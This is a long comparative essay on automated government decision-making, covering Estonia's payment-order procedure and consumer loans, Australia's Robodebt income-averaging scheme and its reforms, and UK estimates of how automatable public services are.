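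Estonian lawmakers considered a stricter version before the procedure took effect in 2006. Vutt's 2011 analysis for the Supreme Court found that the original bill required courts to refuse unconvincing applications. Courts would still have taken the creditor's facts as proven, but they would have had to decide whether those facts justified at least part of the claim. Parliament left this clause out. It could have stopped a claim for the speeding penalty alone, though not the order against Paul, who does owe the rent.

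By 2022 the information system was generating the proposals and orders, and nobody needed to sign them. IDEAL, a project on the digital enforcement of judgments, reports that a judge, an assistant judge or the system itself may issue an order once the statutory conditions are verified. Estonians have described this work as "post office duty". It would be an easy candidate for automation under the German discretion test, because an assistant judge has almost no discretion.

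### What a court must check when nobody objects

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 protects consumers from unfair terms in standard contracts. In a lawsuit, the judge must look for such terms even if the consumer doesn't complain. An order for payment makes this difficult because the court normally doesn't see the contract. Kalamees and Sein trace how the EU's Court of Justice dealt with the problem.

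In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU Court held that a judge who already has the necessary legal and factual information must be allowed to assess a term on late interest before issuing an order, even if the consumer has not objected. *Finanmadrid* (2016) added that a country must allow such a check in at least one of two stages, when a court issues the order or when it enforces it. In a Slovak case, the Court accepted that an official may run the procedure, provided a judge can examine the terms at some stage and objecting is not too difficult.

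A Polish case about the lender Profi Credit shows what "too difficult" means. The borrower had signed a promissory note with the amount left blank, the lender filled in the sum, and the Polish court saw only the note. To contest it, the borrower had to file reasons and evidence within two weeks and pay three quarters of the court fee. The EU Court held that such conditions could discourage people from objecting. Objecting is easier in Estonia, where Paul can return a form without an explanation.

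Kalamees and Sein concluded that the Estonian rules formally met these requirements. An assistant judge who notices a legal problem can pass the file to a judge, who can refuse the order. But assistant judges seldom pass files on, and a creditor can easily hide the problem. The rental company can leave the penalty clause out of its description, or persuade Paul to sign a statement that he owes €1,306. In a second Profi Credit case, in 2019, the EU Court held that a court with serious doubts must examine the terms and may demand the contract, but the Estonian form rarely gives a court any reason for doubt.

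The two scholars also argued that courts should not leave consumer claims entirely to computer systems, including AI. But their own example suggests that replacing the software with a person would not be enough, because a judge who saw only the company's menu choices would also miss the invalid penalty. Any reviewer, human or machine, would need the contract to find it.

For loans, EU law also requires the lender to assess, before granting credit, whether the consumer can repay. In *OPR-Finance* (2020), the EU Court held that national courts must check on their own initiative whether the lender did so. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-572/26, Kangi*, the judgment also bars countries from making the lender's penalty depend on the borrower raising the point within a limitation period. The judgment is harder to reconcile with an order for payment than the earlier cases were, because those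 allowed an easy right of objection to make up for much of what the court did not check.

The evidence is also harder to obtain. A court can see a penalty clause in the contract, but to find out whether the lender checked the borrower's income and other debts, it needs the lender's file from before the loan. The Estonian application has no place for that file.

### Judges withdraw consumer credit

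The Estonian Supreme Court had warned parliament about this procedure in March 2014, saying that people who take quick loans typically know little about the law, so many who deserved protection would not get it. Tarvis and Volens (2025) write in *Krediidivõimelisuse hindamise kohustuse täitmise kontroll maksekäsu kiirmenetluses* that the court recommended an explicit limit on interest and official supervision of lenders. It also asked for better protection for these borrowers, especially in payment orders.

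In November 2023 the Supreme Court (Riigikohus, 2023) ruled that courts handling consumer loans must check the cost of the credit and whether the lender lent responsibly, even if the borrower says nothing. According to Tarvis, an adviser to the court, the ruling applies to every type of procedure, including orders for payment. The Haapsalu department now had to make these checks but had no way to do so under its procedure.

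In May 2025 the courts and the department agreed to stop processing consumer credit claims as expedited payment orders for the time being. Kai Härmand, head of the civil division of Harju District Court, gave the reasons in ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. Härmand explained that a judge in an ordinary case can compare the alleged facts with the evidence, but in a payment order case the judge has no evidence. Härmand added that lenders were giving loans to people who should not have had them, so by issuing the orders "we're just creating more debtors".

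Maris Juha, a judge at the same court, described these loans in ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*. Some lenders look up an applicant's income in the tax authority's records and ask for no bank statements. They then defend the loan on the grounds that the monthly payments are less than half of the borrower's income, which ignores rent and other debts. Härmand's and Juha's accounts show that the problem was common enough for a court to stop presuming that lenders had followed the rules. They do not show what share of all loans is irresponsible, because the two were describing disputes that had reached their court, where bad loans are probably overrepresented.

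The courts did not stop these orders completely. According to Tarvis's slides, an order after May 2025 could include at most the interest set by law. This limit makes sense if a lender that skipped the credit check loses its contractual interest, which Jonna Pechter, the head of the lender Bigbank, expects to happen in lawsuits over many quick loans. A lender that gives up that interest in advance leaves the judge much less to examine.

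The courts reduced automation without Parliament changing the law. The Code of Civil Procedure still allowed consumer credit claims, and the sum limit was still €8,000. There was no vote in Baden-Württemberg either when the share of tax returns that no official sees rose. But the Estonian judges announced their decision and gave a legal reason for it, so lenders and politicians could argue with them.

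### The argument since then

Lenders can still sue, but that route soon became congested. TF Bank's Estonian branch complained to the justice minister in a letter, *Selgitustaotlus* (2026), that since 1 January 2026 all county courts had been assigning only a very limited number of consumer credit disputes to judges, and it invoked the constitutional right to go to court. The bank has an obvious interest in faster collection, but a court that accepts a claim and leaves it waiting hasn't examined the loan either.

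The legal basis of the withdrawal is also uncertain. *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs* (Kalamees, Sein and Saare, 2025), an analysis for the ministry, noted that the EU Court had not yet ruled specifically on credit checks in payment orders, although Estonia's Supreme Court required them. The Supreme Court has since asked the EU Court three questions, and the case was still pending in August 2026.

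The Supreme Court first asks whether EU law allows a country to bar judges from checking the lender's credit assessment in this procedure when nobody checks it at the enforcement stage either. If not, it asks whether the borrower's right to object makes up for the missing check. Borrowers can object without giving reasons, and the case then goes to a judge who can look into the loan. But the papers sent to borrowers don't mention the credit assessment, borrowers may not object because they don't know their rights, and those who object and lose may face much higher costs. If the right to object is not enough, the Supreme Court asks whether judges must disregard the national law that allows consumer credit claims into the procedure.

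According to EU Law Radar, *OPR-Finance* almost certainly answers the first question and points towards a strict answer to the second. If a limitation period of several years was too short for borrowers to invoke their protection, 15 days is hard to defend. This reading is persuasive, but the EU Court could distinguish the two situations because an objection in Estonia needs no legal argument. If the Court answers yes to the third question, what the Estonian judges did voluntarily would become mandatory.

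Liisa Pakosta, the justice minister, sided with the judges in 2025. She told ERR News that the payment order system was under reform, that AI would screen loan applicants, and that a credit register would show lenders what people already owed. Lenders who granted loans improperly would be unable to collect them. The plan would use AI before a loan is made, when a refusal can still prevent the debt.

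Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, adopted the credit information register in early summer 2026, according to *Värske register ennetab ülelaenamist*, a programme by the Estonian accounting outlet Raamatupidaja. The lawyer Katri Tomson told the programme that the real aim is to prevent such cases from arising. The register should make it harder for lenders to claim that they did not know about a borrower's other loans, but it cannot settle disputes over loans granted before it existed. At a joint committee meeting of the Riigikogu in May 2026, banks objected that a bill under discussion was partly ahead of EU case law.

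### What €8,000 measures

The limit for an Estonian order for payment covers the debt and all extras together. Parliament set it at €6,400 on 1 January 2011, according to the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Seletuskiri* (2021). Estonia adopted the euro that day, and €6,400 was almost exactly 100,000 Estonian kroons, so the limit was probably a round number in the old currency. It rose to €8,000 at the start of 2022, as the law firm NJORD's *The new year brings changes in the expedited procedure for orders* explained to clients. The increase let larger claims into the procedure, though they were no easier to judge than before.

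Supporters of value limits can argue that a mistake about a small sum does little harm, that small claims are legally simple, or that a procedure should not cost more than the sum in dispute. These arguments are easy to confuse because all three can justify the same figure. Exceeding a dollar cap in US tax law is itself the error, whereas the Estonian figure does not show whether the creditor is right.

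In a hypothetical case, a shop assistant takes home €1,000 a month and has €150 left after rent, food and payments on an older loan. A lender approves a €2,000 loan, repayable at €180 a month, because €180 is well below half of the borrower's income. The shop assistant soon falls behind, and the lender claims €2,600, of which €600 is interest and charges.

The claim is less than a third of the limit, but paying it would take everything the borrower has left each month for more than 17 months. It is also legally difficult, because a judge would have to find out whether the lender asked about the older loan, what the bank statements would have shown, and what a careful lender would have done with them. If the lender failed in its duty, the borrower may owe little more than the original €2,000. A supplier's claim against a building firm that signed for €50,000 worth of timber and admits it has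 not paid involves hardly any legal difficulty, but the supplier cannot use the procedure.

A limit also caps only the harm in each case. Tarvis puts the number of payment order applications before the change at about 40,000 a year. If a gap in the form led one in ten to include €600 that the debtor did not owe, the errors would add up to €2.4 million a year, compared with €600 for a judge's mistake in one lawsuit.

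The third argument, proportionate expense, is the strongest. Nobody should have to spend €2,000 to recover €400. But this only justifies making a procedure cheaper, and a legislature can do that by cutting the hearing, the lawyers, the written reasons or the examination of evidence. Other procedures with similar limits keep more of these than Estonia's order for payment does.

| Procedure | Main value limit | Who examines a contested or uncontested claim |
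|---|---|---|
| Estonian order for payment | €8,000, including extras | Nobody examines the evidence unless the debtor objects |
| Estonian simplified procedure | €3,500, or €7,000 with extras | A judge, with looser rules on evidence and hearings |
| European Small Claims Procedure | €5,000 | A court, usually in writing, in cross-border disputes |
| England and Wales, small claims track | £10,000 for most claims | A judge, if the defendant contests the claim |
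| British Columbia, Civil Resolution Tribunal | C$5,000 for small claims | A tribunal member, if the parties do not settle |
| German order for payment | None | Nobody examines the evidence unless the debtor objects |

Even when a judge decides a small claim, the court may not take every procedural shortcut. In *Pönkä v. Estonia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that an Estonian court had violated the right to a fair trial by deciding a small claim in writing without explaining why it refused to hold a hearing and take oral evidence.

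Some of these systems also account for the fact that money is a poor measure of difficulty. England and Wales set lower limits for personal injury claims and tenants' claims about repairs, where a modest sum may depend on medical evidence or the state of a home. British Columbia's online tribunal in Canada decides disputes in apartment buildings under shared ownership whatever the amount, because the legislature defined that part of its remit by subject.

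Germany is the most useful comparison, since Estonian lawmakers took inspiration from its Code of Civil Procedure. The code allows courts to process applications for payment orders by machine, with no upper limit on the amount claimed. The debtor can object first to the payment order and then to the enforcement order that follows. But the code excludes a business's claim under a consumer credit contract if the annual interest rate was more than 12 percentage points above the statutory base rate when the parties signed. A lender therefore cannot use the procedure to collect a €500 loan at 40% interest, even though a timber merchant can use it to claim €50,000.

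This exclusion addresses the Estonian judges' concern much more directly than a value limit does. It relies on a number that software can check and picks out loans with a high risk of abuse. But a loan at a moderate rate can still go to someone who cannot repay it.

### The case for a cheap procedure

A plumber whose customer ignores a €400 bill needs a procedure that costs much less than €400. In Estonia the plumber can apply online without a lawyer for €65 and add the fee to the claim. If a lawsuit were the only option, many people in this position would give up, and customers who knew this could stop paying. Most debtors who ignore a proposal for payment may well owe the money. If so, requiring a judge to study each bill would delay payment to many honest creditors in order to catch a smaller number of wrong claims.

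Debtors can benefit from a cheap procedure too. Argo Virkebau, who runs the group that owns the collection agency Julius Inkasso, told ERR News that lawsuit fees cost a debtor about 20 times as much as a payment order. In the shop assistant's case, the court fee for a €2,600 order would be €78, and the creditor could recover at most €20 for a lawyer. Twenty times that total is nearly €2,000, about as much as the original loan. Virkebau's business depends on cheap collection, but the Supreme Court also raised the risk of significantly higher costs in its questions to the EU Court.

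When judges excluded consumer loans from the payment order, the change was particularly disruptive because Estonia had no good alternative for those claims. The EBRD found that the country's simplified procedure was not much simpler in practice than an ordinary lawsuit, and suggested that the efficient payment order had made the simplified procedure less important. The payment order had thus reduced the pressure to create an inexpensive procedure in which a judge reads the evidence.

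One remedy would be to make lenders attach the contract and their credit assessment to the application. A clearer notice to the borrower would also help, but it would rely on the borrower to object, which may not satisfy *OPR-Finance*. If lenders supplied the documents, software could reject applications that had no assessment, and a judge could concentrate on whether the others were adequate. If all 40,000 applications a year were consumer loans and a judge spent half an hour on each, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time posts. That would be a substantial expense for Estonia, which had 154 first-instance judges for civil and criminal cases in 2022. The actual figure would be lower because many of the applications concern other debts.

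## Australia: a benefit investigation becomes arithmetic

Estonian judges stopped issuing payment orders for consumer loans because they had no evidence about the loans. In Australia, by contrast, investigators used to gather evidence of what people on benefits had earned each fortnight, but between 2015 and 2019 the government replaced most of this work with a calculation from annual tax data. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

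A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The report's overview, reprinted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn nothing. Recipients report their earnings to the benefit agency. Employers separately tell the tax office how much they paid each worker, but they only have to say which financial year (July to June) they paid it in.

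Suppose a woman works in a warehouse from July to December and earns 13,000 Australian dollars. Then she loses the job, claims benefits from January to June and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $13,000 that year. Robodebt's software divides this sum by the 26 fortnights in the year.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
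| Number of fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| On benefits? | No | Yes |

In this simplified example, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. She owes nothing, but on the averaged figures the agency appears to have overpaid her by $175 in each of 13 fortnights, or $2,275 in total. The 10% penalty that the scheme could add would bring the claimed debt to $2,502.50.

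If the employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the software would have spread the money over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earned $1,000 in one fortnight while on benefits and concealed it would appear to have earned about $38 in every fortnight of the year, well below the assumed threshold. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Many recipients' earnings were not steady, and Carney notes that the government's own data contradicted the assumption that they were.

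### What the investigators did

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to look at a file. According to the Royal Commission, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed payment records. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances, and often the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

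The last step, calculating a debt from fortnightly earnings, had always been arithmetic. Officers first had to find out those earnings, and no formula can recover 26 separate amounts from their total. Robodebt made the task programmable by using an average of the annual total instead of the actual fortnightly earnings the law required.

### A savings target that investigators could not meet

Employees of Human Services conceived the scheme in 2014, under a government that had listed budget control and debt reduction as its second election priority. In January 2015 the new minister for social services, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The next month Human Services proposed to him and to its own minister that it pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, which it estimated would save $1.2 billion gross.

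At 20,000 files a year, the investigators would have needed 43 years to get through the files. The department could have hired more investigators, but their wages would have reduced the savings, so the plan depended on handling most cases online with hardly any staff. Finding out what someone had earned in a given fortnight was no easier when the discrepancy was smaller, but the department had to treat these files as simple to meet its budget.

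The Royal Commission also found the savings estimate doubtful. A discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the files officers had already reviewed probably accounted for most of the money owed for those years.

The proposal also had a legal problem, which the Department of Social Services, the department responsible for benefit policy, identified before the scheme began. Government lawyers returned to it several times:

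| Date | Legal advice on averaging | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at Social Services doubt that it fits the law | Human Services keeps working on the proposal |
| February 2015 | Social Services advises that the law would have to change | Morrison approves further work, including on the legal changes |
| Early 2017 | An in-house lawyer at Social Services considers it acceptable "as a last resort", citing no statute or case | Social Services gives this advice to the ombudsman |
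| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft concludes that it is not permissible | Nobody finalises the draft or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no statutory basis for it in a case before the Federal Court | Human Services recalculates that person's debt as nil and seeks further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averages alone cannot prove a debt | The government stops relying on them in November |

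The decisive change came between February and March 2015. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet paper that did not mention averaging. It said that the measure needed no legislation and, falsely, that it would not change how the department assessed income. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the legal problem had gone away. To make averaging lawful, parliament would have had to change the rules retrospectively for people who had received benefits years earlier, and the Commission thought such a change would have met strong opposition.

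Ministers on a cabinet committee approved the measure, including its automation, on 25 March, based on a paper that left out what the software would do. In the May budget, the government promised savings of $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from this one. The budget entry, quoted by the blog Eigenmagic, set the money aside to "repair the Budget and fund policy priorities". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who was struck by how far public servants went to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

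The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people's conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments prepared the cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The report classed both as serious corrupt conduct but considered that there was not enough admissible evidence to prosecute. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

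### Recipients had to disprove the debt

Human Services tested the scheme in 2015 and launched it fully in September 2016. It was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year. It later extended the checks to more financial years, up to 2017–18.

Each letter told the recipient to go online and confirm or correct an income figure. If the recipient did not answer, or gave no explanation that the department accepted, the system averaged the figure and raised a debt. Failing to answer an Estonian payment order or an American math error notice has a similar effect, but people can object to those without giving a reason, whereas Robodebt required evidence.

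The warehouse worker would have needed payslips or a letter from her employer, perhaps for work she did five years earlier. When the scheme began, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

People who answered could also end up with a false debt. If the woman correctly confirmed that she had earned $13,000 that year, the system could average the sum over the whole year. Nobody warned her of this.

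Others never saw the letter, because the department wrote to old postal addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients got in touch, so the department could have expected averaging to become the usual outcome. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

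The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The Dutch collection agency for speeding fines had also withheld its number at first. Dutch drivers at least knew which offence the fine was for, but the Australian notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers reported on people who first heard of a debt from a debt collector, families who received demands at Christmas, and a young man's suicide.

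After an internal review, a recipient could appeal free of charge to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where a human member would reconsider the decision. Several members set debts aside because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services corrected those cases but continued to use averaging. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

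Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 of the faulty decisions reached the tribunal, which would be about 400 of the 794,000. The ombudsman investigated in early 2017 but decided not to question the legal basis of averaging in his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

### What it cost

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax data. It was about to settle a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. In that case, the Federal Court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. In 2020 the government promised to refund what people had paid on these debts and to cancel the rest.

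According to the Royal Commission, the refunds came to $746 million for about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total of refunds and cancelled debts at $1.751 billion. The figures in Information Age's *Robodebt a massive failure of government automation*, published after the first class action, add up to almost the same total.

That class action settled in November 2020, providing a further $112 million in compensation. In a second settlement, in September 2025, the government agreed to pay another $475 million, or $548.5 million with costs. The Federal Court approved that settlement on 23 June 2026. By Carney's count, the total is now about $2.4 billion.

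The scheme did not produce the promised savings either. Human Services had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. It also had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries because the online system worked so badly. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the loss at about $565 million. Clarke, who studied the scheme as a failed IT project, puts the net cost at about $3 billion, presumably because he counts more of the consequences.

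### A power without a suitability test

Australian law already allowed computers to make decisions. Since 2001, section 495A of the Migration Act has let the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make any decision the minister may or must make under migration law, according to the law journal LSJ. The law treats the program's decision as the minister's own. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act gives the head of the department a similar power over benefits.

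Neither section requires a decision to be suitable for automation, so a decision that involves weighing a person's whole history qualifies as easily as the calculation of a payment rate. Australia's parliament, like Germany's with tax, gave permission for a whole field at once and let the office-holder choose the types of case. But the power covers only decisions that the office-holder could lawfully make, so if the head of the department could not infer a debt from an average, the software couldn't either.

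Official guidance was more cautious than the statutes. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, published a report on automated decisions. It advised that computers should not exercise discretion and should generally decide only matters that don't require it. *Computer says no* (2017), an article in an Australian law journal, describes the Council as one of the first bodies of its kind to consider the subject. The ombudsman also issued a guide to good practice, and AIhub argues that Robodebt departed from it.

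Human Services could ignore this guidance because no statute required an agency to follow it, or even to record why it had not. The Council later stopped operating, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended bringing it back.

A binding version of the Council's test probably would not have stopped Robodebt. Whether someone was overpaid is a bound decision, so Human Services could have argued that the software exercised no discretion. But the investigators had used judgement to assess evidence, such as whether an employer's dates were right or an explanation was believable, and a test of discretion does not cover that kind of judgement.

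One of the US National Taxpayer Advocate's tests would have worked better here because it requires an agency to search its own records for an explanation first. The warehouse worker's file would have shown that she claimed nothing before January, which strongly suggests she had a job until then.

### The rule and the machine

The Royal Commission blamed automation for much of what happened. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes its view that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Others emphasise that the rule was wrong whoever applied it. The Australian Academy of the Humanities notes that staff following the same procedure could have made the same miscalculations, though more slowly and perhaps with more room for people to challenge them. The Federal Court's declaration supports this second view, because it concerned what averaged data can prove and would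 apply equally to a human decision-maker.

In 2015, Human Services ran a manual version of the rule, in which staff raised debts from the tax data if recipients did not respond. An official who has to follow that instruction cannot protect recipients, so putting a person back into the process would not have been enough. That person would also have needed the time and authority to obtain pay records.

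The unlawful rule explains why the debts were wrong, but not why there were so many. If investigators had applied it to their usual 20,000 files a year for four years, and every file had produced a false debt, there would have been 80,000 debts, about a tenth of the actual number. Investigators who spoke to recipients would probably also have noticed that many had been out of work for part of the year.

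The rule and the automation also depended on each other. The software had only the tax office's totals, so it could calculate fortnightly income only by averaging. If employers had reported each fortnight's pay, the department could have automated much of the work lawfully, but the savings target made it unattractive to wait for that data.

Illegality was only part of what was wrong with Robodebt. If parliament had changed the law in 2015, as Social Services had advised, the warehouse worker could have legally owed the same $2,275. She would have had to repay money she received when she had no other income. Carney considers a future scheme that is legal but otherwise identical to Robodebt, and doubts that the old safeguards would end it without a change of government. The courts stopped Robodebt because it was illegal, and they would have no such ground for stopping this scheme.

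### Reform since 2024

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under it, people would have a clear way to have decisions reviewed, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. In November 2023, the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, in full or in principle, but it did not agree to the Commission's separate proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents.

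Work on the framework has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* opened a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The department's August 2025 summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, described the framework as still under consideration. In July 2026 the government tasked the Attorney-General with developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. As of late 2026, Australia still has no general statute on automated decisions.

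Parliament and the government have since changed several other rules. The government has adopted the Commission's recommendations on budget proposals, so officials who propose a budget measure should now state whether it needs a change in the law. This rule addresses what went wrong in the 2015 cabinet paper, but it still depends on officials telling the truth.

A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. Its leaders can refer a problem that affects many cases to ministers and department heads, and a department must report within three months on what it has done. Carney thinks individuals now have adequate ways to correct a mistake, but that the reforms do much less to prevent large-scale harm. So few wrong decisions reach the tribunal that it may not notice a pattern.

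From 10 December 2026, privacy law will also require agencies to disclose when they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. They will not have to explain how the programs work, whereas Finnish agencies must publish their reasons for automating.

New legislation now gets closer scrutiny too. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission bills, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. Officials must consult the Attorney-General's Department before requesting that authority. The office also warns them that Senate committees will ask whether the automated decisions are discretionary or evaluative, and whether the system might apply fixed criteria where each case deserves individual consideration.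 The November 2025 version gives examples of such judgements, including whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts.

This is Australia's closest equivalent to a suitability test, but it is guidance for new bills and does not narrow the powers that ministers and department heads already hold. Departments have also had problems with other systems since Robodebt. One department paused its automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments after finding that they did not match the legislation. Carney notes that the new tribunal had not detected the problem.

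Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes another case, in aged care. Chaney, an independent member of parliament, says an algorithm determined older people's funding for most of a year, and staff could not override it. After pressure from the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only to "clearly incorrect" results.

Chaney introduced the bill on 7 September 2026, and it was still before parliament in late November. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements. It would also require a risk assessment before an agency automates, a way for humans to override high-risk systems, and a public register. The ban on automating discretion would probably have missed Robodebt, for the same reason as the Council's advice.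 A risk assessment might have caught it, if the assessors had asked how the software would work out what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

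## The United Kingdom: researchers measure how much government work is routine

Researchers in the United Kingdom have tried to measure how much government work is routine before anyone automates it, whereas Australia's benefit agency treated its files as simple to meet a savings target. In an influential early study from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) estimated that central government carries out about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions with the public each year, and that 84% of them are "highly automatable" (*AI for bureaucratic productivity*).

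The 84% is the share of transactions that belong to services whose tasks are mostly routine. The team did not test whether software would decide any cases correctly. Researchers have since collected better data on how officials spend their time, and the government has tried out an AI assistant with 20,000 staff, but neither effort tested decisions about the public.

### Sorting 201 services into tasks

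The team started with 377 services on the government's website, which together handle about 965 million transactions a year. One of them, a check on whether a vehicle is taxed, accounts for more than 600 million. The researchers set aside services that only provide information, and some they could not classify or open. That left 201 services in which officials have to decide something, such as whether to issue a passport. Together they handle the 143 million transactions.

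The volumes are approximate. The government stopped publishing regular figures after 2017, and the team found recorded numbers for only 118 of the 377 services. It used a model to estimate the rest from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. These estimates account for more than a quarter of all transactions, excluding the vehicle tax check.

To find out which tasks a service involves, at least one author read its web page and guidance, followed the steps an applicant takes, and inferred what officials would have to do in response. The author then chose matching tasks from a list of 193 in the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which statisticians use to compare jobs across countries. The team labelled each task routine or non-routine using the economists' test of whether it can be done by following explicit rules.

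Four tasks each came up in more than 100 services: verifying the accuracy of information, recording and sorting information, storing completed documents, and maintaining a computer filing system. The last three overlap so much that a service could collect several points for the same filing work.

### One label can decide the result

For a service with R routine and N non-routine tasks, the team's index is (R − N) / (R + N), which runs from −1 to 1. To make the index easier to read, the team rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Adding 1 and halving the result gives R / (R + N), the share of tasks that are routine. The team called a service automatable if this share was at least 0.75, a threshold they took from earlier studies.

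| Routine tasks | Non-routine tasks | Before rescaling | After rescaling | Automatable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.625 | No |
| 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.71 | No |

The first two rows could describe the same service before and after someone relabels one task. The average service has 7.1 tasks, and a service with seven passes only if no more than one of them is non-routine. The threshold matters as much as the labels. Some studies of jobs use 70%, and the service in the last row would also pass at that level.

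By this measure, 149 of the 201 services are automatable, including all those run by the two driving agencies. Services for benefits and childcare score among the lowest. Only one service scores below 0.5.

The 84% is less fragile than the table suggests, because 66 services contain only routine tasks. The roughly 70 services that score at least 0.9 handle about 90 million of the 143 million transactions, and very few of them would fail because of one changed label. A mistake in the shared list would affect the figure more. If the list classes verifying information as routine, as seems likely, changing that label would lower the scores of more than a hundred services.

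There is a good case for changing it in some of them. A clerk who compares a passport number with a database is verifying information, and so was the Australian investigator who asked an employer which fortnights someone had worked. A program can compare the numbers by following a written rule, but the investigator's task may require deciding whom to believe.

### Filing counts as much as judging

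The index gives every task the same weight. Suppose a department pays grants to people in hardship. For each application, officials record the details, check an identity number, look up the applicant's income, store the documents, update a database, issue the payment and send a letter. They also decide whether the applicant's circumstances amount to hardship. Seven of the eight tasks are routine, so the service scores 0.875 and counts as automatable. But the hardship decision determines who gets the money, and German law would probably not let a machine make it if the statute gave officials discretion.

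The score therefore measures the work around a decision more than the decision itself. Software could plausibly do most of the clerical work in 84% of these transactions. To find out whether it could also make the decisions, someone would have to look at the one or two tasks that determine the outcome.

Straub and colleagues mostly use the figure in the first sense. They calculate that saving an average of one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free about 2 million working hours a year, or roughly 1,200 years of full-time work. By the paper's rough count, the organisations that run these services employ about 76,000 junior service staff, so the saving would be less than 2% of those employees' time.

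The authors acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. They worked from their desks without the agencies' help and inferred what officials do from what applicants see. Their task list was not written for the British public sector, and economists dispute which tasks are routine. The equal weights could overstate or understate the potential for automation. The authors also had no measure of how much the agencies had already automated, so some of the potential they found may already have been realised, particularly at the driving agencies.

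In the researchers' defence, they estimated the potential for automation and did not propose replacing staff. They write that technology can or should fully replace very few occupations, especially in public services, and that automation would free officials for tasks that need judgement and discretion. They also ask for further research with the people who deliver public services.

### Twenty harder services

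Generative AI can also do some non-routine tasks, so the team ran a second test on 20 high-volume services that had scored below 0.75. The team graded each service's potential for generative AI as none, low, medium or high, taking into account the tasks, how staff organise the work and the tools they use.

Fourteen services had medium potential for automation, including applications for benefits and visas. Only one, a register of landlords' exemptions from minimum energy efficiency standards, had high potential. The remaining five had low potential or none. Straub and colleagues concluded that generative AI has the potential to automate even more than the routine share of the work.

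That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because the grades by design do not distinguish between helping an official and replacing one. A visa service could get a medium grade because a language model can draft letters to applicants, even if an official still decides every case. However, the models have improved greatly since 2024, so the grades probably understate what the software can do now.

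### From routine tasks to £45 billion

In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made a much larger claim. Its *State of digital government review* put the unrealised savings and productivity benefits of fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending.

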